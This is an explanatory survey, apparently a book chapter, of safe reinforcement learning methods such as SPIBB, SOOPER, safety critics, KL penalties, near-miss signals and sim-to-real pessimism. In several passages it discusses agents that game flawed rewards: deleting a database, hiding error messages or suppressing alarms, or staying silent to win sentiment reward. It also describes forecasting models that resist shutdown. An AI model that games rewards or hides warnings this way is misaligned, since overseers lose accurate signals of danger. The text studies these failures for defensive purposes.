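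The guarantee assumes that the world still works as it did when the robot made the records. It also covers only one update. Thomas (2017) corrected the original paper on this point in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. If each update has a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in k updates is at most k × 5%, so after 20 updates the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing.

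A more basic problem for catastrophes is that the test concerns expected return. Suppose a new policy earns 0.1 more per run before penalties but adds one fall in every 1,000 runs. If the penalty for a fall is 50, the new policy is still 0.05 better on average, so it would pass the test with enough data.

### Copying the old policy where data are thin

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) restricts which parts of the policy may change. Its method, SPIBB, counts how often the records contain each action in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. The new policy gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

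Suppose the threshold is 100 and the records suggest that the landing is better than the corridor. The table gives the new policy at the junction after 400 visits and after 500.

| Visits | Corridor trips | Landing trips | New probability of corridor | New probability of landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 320 | 80 | 80% | 20% |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 0% | 100% |

After 400 visits, the landing is still below the threshold, so it keeps its 20%. The corridor is the only well-tested action, so it gets the other 80%. With two actions, the policy stays the same until both have passed the threshold.

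At the top step, the old policy never drives forward, so the count for that action is 0 and SPIBB copies a probability of 0. The robot will never drive off the edge, however high its value estimate for doing so, and it needs neither a penalty nor an example of a fall.

Counts protect less reliably against rare accidents. If one landing crossing in 1,000 ends in a fall, the first 100 crossings have a 90% chance of including no falls. SPIBB would then send the robot across the landing every time, and the robot would fall five times as often as before.

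Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy's expected return is at most slightly below the old policy's if the threshold is high enough. The thresholds they used in practice were far too low to guarantee this. In one experiment, they used a threshold of 20 for an agent moving around a grid of 25 squares. At 95% confidence, their formula then allows a loss of more than 100, although the return can never exceed 1.

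The evidence that SPIBB works at such thresholds is therefore experimental. Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid experiment 100,000 times. Ordinary learning from the records beat the old policy on average but fairly often produced a terrible policy, because it relied on actions that the records contained only once or twice. A relaxed version of SPIBB did better than the old policy even in the worst 1% of runs. SPIBB also improved the policy in a simulated helicopter task, where ordinary learning made it much worse.

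The relaxed version may lower the probability of a thinly tested action but may not raise it. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) points out that the relaxed version has no safety guarantee, although it did better than the strict version in benchmarks. The relaxed rule makes sense for dangerous actions because the robot can drop an action immediately after a fall, whereas under the strict rule it would keep copying the action until the records contained 100 examples.

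### Exploring within a budget

An agent that learns only from old records can't find a route that the old policy never took. Wendl and colleagues designed an algorithm, SOOPER, that explores but returns control to the prior policy before exploration can become too dangerous.

Before each action, SOOPER adds the harm done so far in the run to a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy. If the total is below a fixed limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the prior policy takes over and stays in control until the run ends.

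The estimate, a form of safety critic, comes from a world model made of several neural networks. Each predicts what will happen next, and SOOPER adds a safety margin to the estimate wherever their predictions disagree. Suppose that each bump counts as 1, the delivery robot's limit is 3, and it has had one bump. The networks predict another 0.5 bumps if it crosses the landing, and their disagreement adds 0.8. The total is 2.3, so the robot goes ahead. Nearer the stairs, the margin for disagreement rises to 2, so the total reaches 3.5 and the prior policy takes over. (Discounting would change these numbers slightly.) The robot's data from this run make the networks agree more closely, so it may get further next time.

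Between runs, the agent trains its own policy inside the world model, where it can drive down the stairs without damage. Each imagined run ends where the prior policy would take over. The agent receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there. If that estimate is 0.4 and another route earns 0.6 without a takeover, the agent learns to prefer that route. It also gets a bonus for going where the networks disagree, because data from those places improve the model most.

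Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost of every training run stays within the budget. They assume that the prior policy stays within the budget under every model that fits the agent's initial knowledge, and that the real world always lies within the model's stated uncertainty. They also assume that random disturbances follow a normal distribution. Their last assumption is that the effects of actions change smoothly, at a rate with a known limit, which is harder to justify at the edge of a staircase, where a slightly longer step can cause a fall.

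The guarantee still concerns an average, so any budget above zero allows an occasional fall. A budget of zero would keep the prior policy in control permanently, because the sum can never be below zero, and the robot would learn nothing new. Wendl and colleagues leave stricter constraints on particular states to future work.

In tests, SOOPER had to improve prior policies trained under conditions different from those it then faced. On all five simulated tasks, its average amount of unsafe behavior stayed within the limit throughout training, and it earned at least as much reward as any competing algorithm that also stayed within the limit. SOOPER also worked when its prior policy came from two million recorded steps instead of a simulator, and when the agent saw only camera images.

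Wendl and colleagues then trained a small remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car made 60 control decisions a second, and its prior policy came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, its reward roughly doubled, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout. This is good evidence that the method works outside simulation, but a toy car can hit a tyre without lasting harm. The practical version also relies on neural networks estimating their own uncertainty accurately, which the theorem assumes without proof.

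In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, if the agent starts with a policy that satisfies every constraint with room to spare, then with high probability all the policies it runs during training satisfy them too. Without such a policy, the agent may violate the constraints early in training, while it looks for one. As in SOOPER, the constraints apply to expected costs.

### What demonstrations leave out

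A prior policy can also come from people. An engineer could record a porter delivering parcels for a month and train the robot to imitate the porter. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) found that SPIBB usually works about as well with an imitation of the old policy as with the policy itself.

Imitation is less reliable over long runs, because small errors lead to states that the demonstrations don't cover. The porter never drifts towards the stairs, so the recordings don't show how to steer away from them. Suppose the robot has a 0.1% chance of leaving the porter's route at each step and never finds its way back. On average, it spends about 5 steps of a 100-step run off the route, but about 370 steps of a 1,000-step run. A person can supply the missing examples by taking over when the robot drifts, but this requires someone to watch the robot.

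The engineer could instead try to infer which rules the porter was following. Suppose the porter always uses the back corridor, although the route across the landing is 20 steps shorter. If the porter wants to finish quickly, he must have some reason to avoid the landing, and the engineer can treat the landing as forbidden. But the engineer can't tell from the recordings whether the reason is the stairs, a wet floor or a meeting room next door. The inference also fails if the porter just likes the view from the corridor.

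A robot can infer a safety rule from demonstrations only where breaking the rule would have helped the demonstrator. Suppose the robot learns from recordings of a porter delivering parcels with a trolley. The porter never pushes the trolley down the stairs, but doing so wouldn't deliver a parcel any sooner, so the porter would avoid the stairs even if they were safe. The recordings are therefore no evidence that the stairs are dangerous. If the robot later finds a reward at the bottom, it will have no inferred rule against taking the stairs.

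Allowing only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour is safer. If two porters each average less than one bump per run, a robot that tosses a coin before each run to choose which one to copy also averages less than one, as long as it copies them accurately. The engineer doesn't need to know the rules. However, the robot can only recombine what the porters did, and the limit on bumps again holds only on average.

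### A safe start for learning from human feedback

Language models also learn much of their prior policy by imitation, first from human text and then often from example answers. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* studies how to improve such a model without making it unsafe at any point in training. The proof assumes that training starts from a model that already meets every harmlessness threshold with some margin. The paper suggests using a model fine-tuned on example answers as this starting point.

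Evaluators judge whether the model's answers are acceptable and which of two answers is better. The algorithm uses these judgements to cautiously estimate the remaining margin, then limits each update so that the model loses at most half of it. If the margin is 0.4, at least 0.2 is left after the update. The algorithm also pushes the model away from the threshold, more strongly as the margin shrinks.

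In an experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, this algorithm never broke the threshold. With an earlier algorithm that guarantees safety only on average over training, 43.5% of the intermediate models broke it. The cautious algorithm raised the model's helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, while the earlier one reached 2.94.

The experiment used simulated evaluators and adjusted only eight parameters, to keep the computation manageable. Part of the bound on the number of human judgements grows with the fifth power of the number of parameters, so the method is far from practical for a full model. The thresholds also apply to average harmlessness, so a model that gives one disastrous answer among thousands of harmless ones could meet them throughout training.

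### Why staying close to a trusted policy may not be enough

A more common safeguard is to penalise a language model for moving away from its starting policy. The usual measure of distance is the *KL divergence*, the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's outputs. Its unit is the nat. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this penalty:

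new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose that in one task out of a million, the starting model would issue a command that deletes a database. Because of a flaw in the automatic check, the command earns a reward 1 higher than an honest answer does. The formula raises the command's probability to about 2% with β = 0.1, and to 99.8% with β = 0.05. Only a command that starts with a probability of exactly zero is sure to stay at zero. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) similarly notes that in robotics this kind of penalty gives limited safety guarantees during training.

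*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a problem that remains even if the permitted distance is small. Developers trust certain people, but the starting model only predicts what those people would do. Suppose that experienced engineers never delete the database, while a model trained on their records gives the delete command a probability of 0.1%. The model is an excellent predictor, because the engineers' divergence from it is only 0.001 nats. An agent that behaves exactly like the model deletes the database in 0.1% of tasks. It has no divergence from the model, but its divergence from the engineers is infinite because it sometimes does something they never do.

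The problem is worst in new situations. An ideal predictor would weigh every possible explanation of the engineers' behaviour, giving more weight to simpler ones. Each explanation has a twin that makes the same predictions until some new event, such as the first fire alarm, and then predicts whatever earns the most reward. Records from before the first alarm fit both explanations equally well. If describing the event and the switch takes 20 extra bits, the twin keeps at least about a millionth of the original explanation's weight. An agent can then act as the twin predicts for a total penalty of about 14 nats.

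Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. After any event that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the predictor. The bound on its distance from the predictor depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event and the reward, and not directly on the amount of training data. More data makes simple new events rarer, but extremely slowly. The result matters because a flawed reward can be highest for harmful behaviour.

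To test whether a real model behaves at all like this, researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and gave it more reward when a simulated student's replies had positive sentiment. They capped its divergence from the starting model, Mixtral, at 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. Ten nats is enough for the agent to always do something that Mixtral would do once in 22,000 conversations.

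With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its allowance on the first few silences. These made further silence more likely under the starting model, so continuing used very little more. Silence was even more frequent in longer conversations. An automated judge rated the starting model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons.

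The silence was harmless, and the experiment did not test the theory's claim that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple to describe. The theorem also concerns an ideal predictor that no computer can run. But the experiment shows how a limit on total distance can permit a complete change of behaviour, if the agent incurs the distance at the start and the model then predicts the new behaviour as normal.

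Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the predictor with a pessimistic one. It uses several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give the deletion command probabilities of 0, 0.1% and 2%, the pessimistic predictor gives it 0. The probabilities of all the actions may then add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true model of the person is among those considered, staying close to the pessimistic predictor also means staying close to the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute a reliable version for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues also expect the method to limit how far an agent can surpass people.

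### When new abilities outgrow the prior policy

Each of these methods can extend safe behaviour only as far as existing knowledge allows. Yang and colleagues prove that the region an agent can explore safely grows as its world model improves, and that the model improves as the region grows. Eventually the data from inside the region give no further information about what is safe outside it, and the region stops growing and the model stops improving.

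A new ability can take an agent past that limit at once. Suppose the delivery robot gets an arm and can now call the lift. The old records contain no lift journeys, so SPIBB would never use the lift. SOOPER would return control to the prior policy if its networks made conflicting predictions about the other floors. If the predictions matched but were wrong, the robot could arrive on a floor where nobody has tested the prior policy, and returning control would no longer make it safe.

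A coding agent may never have deleted a database because it never had permission to. If its developers give it administrator access, its clean record is little evidence of how it will use that access. Before the agent starts to explore, they need a policy for the new situation that they have good reason to consider safe.

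## Near misses and early warning signs as training signal

The delivery robot sometimes skids to a halt with one wheel over the top step. This is a *near miss*, an event that came close to a catastrophe, or shared its early causes, but did no lasting harm. Near misses are often far more common than catastrophes, so a robot that could learn from them might never need to fall. But the usual penalty applies only to falls, so the designers need another way to score near misses.

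### How a failure label spreads backwards

Many methods use a *safety critic*, a learned estimate of the probability that an action will lead to a catastrophe. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, define it by the equation

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × average of Q_risk(s′, a′).

Here c is 1 if the state s is a failure and 0 otherwise. The average is over the possible next states s′ and the actions a′ that the agent's current policy would take there. The discount factor γ_risk makes later failures count for less.

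Suppose the robot is rolling towards the stairs and its policy never brakes. With γ_risk = 0.8, the critic's estimate is 1 at the bottom of the stairs, 0.8 one step earlier, 0.64 two steps earlier and 0.33 five steps earlier. If the robot treats any estimate above 0.3 as dangerous, it has five steps' warning. Thananjeyan and colleagues used these settings in one of their tasks. With a γ_risk of 1, the estimate would be the probability of ever failing, but they found that too high a value spread the estimate so widely that it barely distinguished safe states from unsafe ones.

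The critic trains on stored steps repeatedly, so a single recorded fall can raise its risk estimates all the way back along the robot's path. The estimates rise less for steps further from the fall, whereas the fear radius of Lipton and colleagues gives every state within a fixed number of steps of a catastrophe the same label.

Like the fear model, though, the critic needs at least one failure to learn from. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) say in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* that an agent cannot avoid failure entirely if it learns only online and from a yes-or-no failure label.

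Their method is meant to keep the number small by making the critic overestimate danger. Training raises the critic's risk estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. An action that the policy has started to favour but has rarely tried therefore looks riskier than the data alone suggest. Before each move, the agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy and accepts only those whose estimated risk is below a threshold. If none qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

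Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, if the critic overestimates enough, each new policy's expected probability of failure stays below a chosen limit with high probability. In five simulated tasks, such as pushing a block without toppling it, the method cut the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Even with the limit set to 0, the agents failed quite a few times early in training, while the critic was still inaccurate. Average failures dropped below the chosen limits after about 500 episodes.

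### What a graded signal adds

If the label records only whether the robot fell, a near miss can wrongly lower the critic's estimate of the risk. Suppose the critic puts the chance of a fall at 0.30 when the robot crosses the landing fast, and the robot does so and stops one centimetre from the edge. It hasn't fallen and is now standing still, so the critic's target is 0, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate drops to 0.27. A few falls over thousands of crossings would correct the estimate, but the aim was to avoid those falls.

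The designers could instead use a danger signal that is 0 until the robot comes within half a metre of the edge, then rises steadily to 1 at the edge. Stopping one centimetre away then gives a target of 0.98, and the estimate rises from 0.30 to about 0.37. The robot becomes more cautious without having fallen. However, the designers must already know that distance to the edge is what matters. The estimate is also no longer a probability of falling, since a robot with excellent brakes may be quite safe one centimetre from the edge.

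Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested a graded signal on a simulated car that had to avoid traps. The car starts with 25 health points, loses one for every step it spends in a trap and dies when none are left. A yes-or-no label for death would count the first 24 of those steps as safe, while a penalty for every step in a trap penalizes the first one too. Their method again failed much less often than the others, but all the methods received the graded signal, so the comparison doesn't show how many deaths the signal itself prevented.

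### Causing failures on purpose

If the critic needs examples of failure, people can collect them in advance under controlled conditions. Recovery RL trains its critic on such examples before the agent starts its task. It also trains a separate *recovery policy* only to lower the critic's estimate. When the estimate for the agent's proposed action is above the threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead.

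Thananjeyan and colleagues tried this on a surgical research robot that had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching plastic obstacles. They first recorded 6,000 steps by placing the arm in random positions and steering it towards the nearest obstacle, and 649 of these steps ended up breaking the rule. During training, their method then achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method. In six simulated tasks, it achieved 2 to 20 times as many.

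In a simulated task where an arm pulls one block out from among others, the method did much worse without the advance data. It needed only about 1,000 recorded steps, which would contain around 18 violations at the full set's rate. A plain penalty, which used no advance data, was surprisingly effective for such a simple method, but the best penalty size ranged from 20 to 3,000 depending on the task.

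The remaining violations had different causes. In the block task, the recovery policy was already in control in at least 95% of them, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy couldn't avert it. A human supervisor might have helped if the critic had alerted one. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not in control when violations occurred, so the critic had missed the danger and wouldn't have alerted a supervisor.

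Deliberate failure works when failures do little harm, as when a robot touches a piece of plastic. To teach the delivery robot about the staircase, an engineer could let it roll off a low step onto foam, but the robot would then have to recognise the staircase as the same kind of danger. To rehearse the loss of a company's only database, an engineer would have to use a copy.

### Learning from the emergency brake

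An emergency brake can automatically provide near misses to train on. In *SAFER*, Srouji, Thomas and colleagues (2022) trained a wheeled robot in a real office to correct a human driver's commands. The brake uses the robot's speed, known braking ability and distance sensors to predict collisions, and stops the robot as hard as it can when one is imminent. Each emergency stop reduces the reward by 35, and passing close to obstacles brings a smaller, graded penalty.

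The brake sometimes stops the robot unnecessarily, but Srouji and colleagues treat every activation as a warning. The signal therefore errs on the side of caution, and the robot gets many more examples. The table shows what happened when an expert drove through a part of the office that the robot had not seen in training.

| System | Collisions in one hour | Emergency stops in one hour | Collisions in ten minutes of trying to crash |
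|---|---|---|---|
| No safety system | 14 | – | – |
| Emergency brake only | 4 | 27 | 5 |
| Brake and learned policy | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Full system, which also searches for a better move near the policy's choice | 1 | 3 | 0 |

With the brake alone, there were almost seven emergency stops for every collision. The full system reduced both, which suggests that the robot was avoiding danger and not just the brake. The numbers come from single driving sessions, so the difference between one collision and three may be luck. The robot also didn't learn from near misses that collisions are dangerous, because the engineers had built that knowledge into the brake.

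### The arithmetic of precursors

A *precursor* is an event that usually has to happen before a catastrophe can. Suppose the delivery robot can fall only if it enters the landing too fast, then crosses a line near the edge, then fails to stop. The probability of a fall is the product

P(too fast) × P(crosses the line, if too fast) × P(falls, if across the line).

If a robot enters the landing too fast on 1 in 100 trips, crosses the line on 1 in 100 of those fast entries, and falls on 1 in 100 of those crossings, it falls about once in a million trips. In 10,000 trips, it will enter too fast about 100 times and cross the line about once, with a 1% chance of a fall. A penalty for falls will therefore probably never apply, while a penalty for fast entries will apply about 100 times. If that penalty makes fast entries ten times rarer, falls also become ten times rarer, provided that the other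 two probabilities stay the same.

Those probabilities must be conditional on the earlier stages. The brakes may fail on 1 in 1,000 trips overall but on 1 in 10 of the trips where the robot has already skidded across the line, because a wet floor causes both problems. Using the overall rate would make the robot look a hundred times safer than it is.

The last probability is hard to measure, because the robot crosses the line only once in 10,000 trips. *Multilevel splitting*, a standard way to simulate rare events, gets round this by restarting runs partway through:

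1. Simulate 1,000 trips and save the exact state of the 10 or so in which the robot enters the landing too fast.
2. Start 1,000 new runs from those saved states, and save the 10 or so that cross the line.
3. Start 1,000 runs from there, and count the falls.

If 10 runs end in a fall, the estimate is (10/1,000)³, or one in a million, after only 3,000 runs. Under ideal conditions, its standard error is about 55% of the estimate, and ordinary simulation would need about 3.4 million trips to be as precise. The real error is larger, because all the later runs start from a few saved states. The method also requires a system that can restart from a saved state with fresh randomness, such as a simulator or an isolated computer, so it can't be used in a real building.

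### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

For a language model, a near miss can be a harmless answer to a question that had a small chance of producing a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the question's *elicitation probability*. Developers can estimate it by sampling many answers. They can calculate the chance of one exact wording directly from the model.

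Jones and colleagues use the most dangerous questions in a small test to forecast the most dangerous ones in a much larger set. If p is the probability exceeded by one question in n, they assume that

log(1/n) = a × ψ + b, where ψ = −log(−log p),

and fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The formula means that −log p shrinks by a fixed factor each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability p above 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has one above 1 in 10,000. Between those two points, −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, so the forecast multiplies it by two thirds for each tenfold increase in the number of questions. Without having seen a single harmful answer, the developers can forecast a probability of about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 questions and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

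Jones and colleagues asked 2024 models how to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability that any single question, among as many as 90,000, would elicit the instructions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. For multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting shutdown, the average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, versus 0.12 for the simpler method.

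Developers can also use the highest-scoring questions to find examples to penalise, because repeatedly sampling answers to them produces harmful ones soonest. Nobody has to act on these answers, so developers can penalise the behaviour before it does any damage.

These forecasts depend on only ten scores and assume that people will ask the same kinds of questions after release as in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the questions change, for example when users adapt their requests to the model. They also checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in requests, far short of the billions that a widely used model may receive.

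### Where warnings fail

Some catastrophes have no useful precursor. If a coding agent would delete a database only when it has access to a real one with no backup, its probability of doing so in tests may be zero, and extrapolating from the test results will not reveal the danger.

Near misses can also have different causes from catastrophes. Suppose that in a million trips, the robot has 10,000 near misses from speeding, one of which turns into a fall, and ten from sensor faults, five of which turn into falls. Penalising near misses could eliminate the speeding and reduce near misses by 99.9%, but falls would drop only from six to five. The engineer could easily conclude from the drop in near misses that the robot had become much safer.

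An agent may also learn to suppress the warning without removing the danger. If the delivery robot loses reward whenever its brake detects an edge, it can avoid the penalty by staying away from edges or by approaching them at an angle that its sensors miss. If the penalty applies only to the brake, both behaviours earn the same reward. Similarly, a coding agent that loses reward for error messages may learn to hide them. The Road Runner agent that found a corner where the Blocker failed to detect danger did something similar.

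Designers can make it harder for an agent to suppress an alarm by keeping the alarm outside the agent's control and checking it against a second measurement. In Srouji and colleagues' tests, the number of real collisions served as this check. Designers can't wait for a true catastrophe to happen, so they need another independent warning, such as a camera on the landing that doesn't affect the robot's reward.

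### Near misses that look like successes

People also misread near misses, which matters if they label an agent's mistakes or decide when the agent is safe to use. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure. The ratings depended on whether the project had failed, which is also all that a yes-or-no label records.

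Dillon and Tinsley then told some participants about earlier near misses and withheld this information from others. Those who had the information chose a riskier option. It made them feel safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Surviving a risk is some evidence that the risk is small, but this result suggests that people also become more comfortable with the same odds.

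Tinsley has since written that near misses precede many, if not most, man-made disasters. Most near misses are not followed by a disaster, so not every one is a good predictor. But organisations can get better at noticing them. Research at NASA, reported by Design World, found that people recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the project's significance.

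In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, but the operators closed off the leak in time. Eighteen months later, the same type of failure led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run an Accident Sequence Precursor programme to assess near misses. Its analysts use a model of the plant to calculate how likely damage to the reactor core was, given what had already gone wrong. They count an event as a precursor if that probability was at least one in a million, even if the core was unharmed, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand.

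The delivery robot's designers could set penalties in the same way. If 1 in 100 crossings of the line ends in a fall, penalizing each crossing by 0.5 gives the same average penalty per crossing as penalizing each fall by 50, but the robot is penalized 100 times as often. To set the penalty for crossing, the designers have to know how often a crossing ends in a fall. If they can't learn this from real falls, they need a model of the robot and the building, and the penalty will be wrong wherever that model is wrong.

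## Catastrophes in simulators and in learned world models

In a simulator, the delivery robot's penalty of 50 works as the engineer intended, because the robot has plenty of harmless falls to learn from. It will learn to avoid the real staircase only if the simulator registers the damage and the actions that cause falls in the building also cause them in the simulation. Engineers can write a simulator by hand from the laws of physics, or an algorithm can learn a world model from recorded experience, and the two methods can produce errors in different places.

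### Simulating the damage

Most robot simulators calculate forces and movements but don't keep track of whether anything breaks. A robot that slams a plate onto a table leaves the simulated plate intact, so it completes the task and loses no reward. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, added damage to two widely used simulators. Every object, including the robot, starts with 100 points of health. It loses points when a force, a temperature or an amount of liquid exceeds what it can bear. The mechanical damage in one time step is

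Λ × max(load − threshold, 0),

where the load is a weighted sum of the contact forces on the object, and Λ is higher for fragile objects. If a plate has a threshold of 20 and a Λ of 0.5, a load of 30 costs it 5 points and a load of 19 costs it nothing.

The agent's reward is the task reward minus a penalty proportional to the total damage. With this penalty, an agent that learned from scratch to place a plate succeeded safely in over 80% of attempts, meaning that every object kept more than 95 points. With the task reward alone, almost no attempts were safe. For agents that already had a policy, the penalty raised safe success from 20% to 100% in moving a cup of water, and from 13% to 33% in putting a cereal box on a shelf. The smaller gain in the cereal-box task may be because training could steer the existing policy but not change its weights.

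Balaji and colleagues also tested a real robot arm, using policies trained by imitation instead of with the penalty. One policy learned from demonstrations that people had recorded without seeing the damage, and the other from a set that excluded every demonstration with noticeable damage. Over 20 attempts each at shelving a box and pouring water, unsafe behaviour fell from 75% with the first policy to 15% with the second, which also completed slightly more tasks. The simulated damage was therefore realistic enough to identify demonstrations that are safer to copy.

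A policy trained with the penalty could be harder to transfer to the real world. People set the thresholds by hand for each object, and the formulas only approximate how things break. If the plate's threshold is too high, reinforcement learning may find a quick, rough movement that stays just below it but breaks a real plate. Someone demonstrating the task has no reason to look for such a movement.

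### Training on many floors at once

The simulated physics will also differ from the real physics, which engineers call the *sim-to-real gap*. The real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, or the robot's brakes may be weaker. A common remedy is *domain randomisation*, which trains the agent in many versions of the simulator with different friction, mass or motor strength. A robot trained this way can't rely on one exact braking distance.

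However, when domain randomisation is combined with a safety limit, the limit usually applies only to the average harm across all versions. Suppose nine simulated floors are dry and one is wet, and falls may occur in at most 1% of runs. A robot that never falls on the dry floors but falls in 5% of runs on the wet one falls in 0.5% of runs on average, which is within the limit. If the real floor is wet, the robot will fall five times as often as the limit allows.

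More variety in training doesn't necessarily help. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated race car that trained with a range of throttle settings and then moved to a more realistic simulator. The car broke its safety limit there even after the researchers made the training range four times as wide.

Their own method makes the agent pessimistic wherever the simulator may be wrong. It starts from a bound on the expected harm in the real world:

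real cost ≤ average simulated cost + average of [γL / (1 − γ) × D(s, a)].

D(s, a) measures how far the simulated result of action a in state s is from the real one. L measures how sharply the expected future cost can change between neighbouring states. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the multiplier is 99L, so even a small mismatch can matter a lot.

Nobody can measure D without trying the action in the real world. The method of As and colleagues therefore estimates it from disagreement between simulators. At every step, it computes the next state in several randomised versions and replaces the ordinary cost c(s, a) with

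c(s, a) + λ × v(s, a),

where v(s, a) is the variance of the predicted next states, summed over all the numbers that describe a state, and λ sets the degree of pessimism. The agent has to keep this higher cost below the original limit.

Suppose four simulators predict how far the delivery robot will be from the stairs after its next action. If it drives slowly, they predict 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 metres. The variance is 0.00005, and with λ = 20 the extra cost is only 0.001. If it brakes hard at full speed, they predict 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 metres. The variance is 0.0125 and the extra cost is 0.25. Braking like this twice would reach the cost limit of 0.5 even if the robot hit nothing, so it learns to slow down earlier.

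The researchers tested this on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, both trained only in simulation. The four-legged robot had to follow movement commands while keeping its joints out of the outer quarter of their range, where its legs can collide. With plain domain randomisation, both machines stayed within their limits in simulation but went far over them in reality. With the pessimistic cost, they stayed within the limits in both, judging by five real trials of the car and ten of the four-legged robot. The car also performed its task better with the pessimistic cost, because with plain domain randomisation it often overshot the goal.

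These trials are good evidence that avoidance can transfer from a simulator to a physical machine. But the limits again apply to average cost, and someone has to choose λ. The paper recommends starting with a high value and lowering it on the real machine until the measured cost is close to the limit. This makes sense for a joint that sometimes bends too far, but an engineer who wants to prevent even one fall can't tune the robot this way and has to know in advance that the first value is high enough.

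Disagreement also reveals only the uncertainty that engineers put into the simulators. If every version has a dry floor, they may all predict the same braking distance, even though it is too short for a wet floor. The paper's proof assumes that the real world is close to the simulated versions, and its bound includes an error that comparing more versions does not remove. In practice, the method can tolerate some omissions. A simulated race car trained without realistic tyre forces still stayed within its limit when the researchers added them, and none of the competing methods achieved this.

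### How a small error grows

A simulator that predicts the next step almost correctly can still be badly wrong fifty steps ahead. It uses each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction, so errors accumulate.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, derive a simple limit on the total. Let Δ be the largest error that the model makes in a single step. Let K be the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states when the agent takes the same action in both. The error after n steps is then at most K times the error after n − 1 steps, plus Δ. Adding this up gives

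error after n steps ≤ Δ × (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

Old errors shrink if K is below 1, as when a guide rail pushes a robot back towards the same path, and grow if K is above 1, as when a pole starts to tip over. The table shows the limit for a model that predicts the delivery robot's position to within 1 cm per step.

| Steps ahead | K = 0.8 | K = 1 | K = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 cm | 5 cm | 7.4 cm |
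| 10 | 4.5 cm | 10 cm | 26 cm |
| 20 | 4.9 cm | 20 cm | 1.9 m |
| 50 | 5.0 cm | 50 cm | 455 m |

Suppose the model predicts that the robot will stop 20 cm from the edge. With K = 1.2, the robot can trust that prediction five steps ahead but not ten. The actual error may be much smaller than the limit, although Asadi and colleagues show that the limit is tight for deterministic linear systems.

K is larger at the edge of the staircase than any value in the table. Two robots may be 1 cm apart, one on each side of the edge. If one starts to fall and they are 20 cm apart one time step later, K is at least 20.

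Errors in predicted rewards add up over successive steps. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) bounds this error for a model that predicts one step at a time, and the bound grows in proportion to H(H − 1)/2, where H is the number of steps. This factor is 45 for ten steps and 4,950 for a hundred. If the model is instead trained to predict several steps ahead directly, the factor in one part of the bound falls to H − 1, which is 9 for ten steps and 99 for a hundred, but another part still grows in proportion to H(H − 1)/2.

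### Learning from imagined falls

Thomas and colleagues designed their algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), for dangers that an agent can foresee a short time ahead. A car, for example, never has to look further ahead than the time it needs to stop. An engineer gives the algorithm a description of the unsafe states, and it learns the physics from the agent's own experience:

1. The agent acts at random to collect its first data.
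2. It runs an episode with its current policy and stores every step.
3. The algorithm trains several neural networks to predict the next state and reward from the stored data.
4. It recalculates the penalty from the highest and lowest rewards so far, using the threshold formula.
5. Starting from stored states, it imagines what the current policy would do over the next ten steps. It picks one of the networks at random to predict each step.
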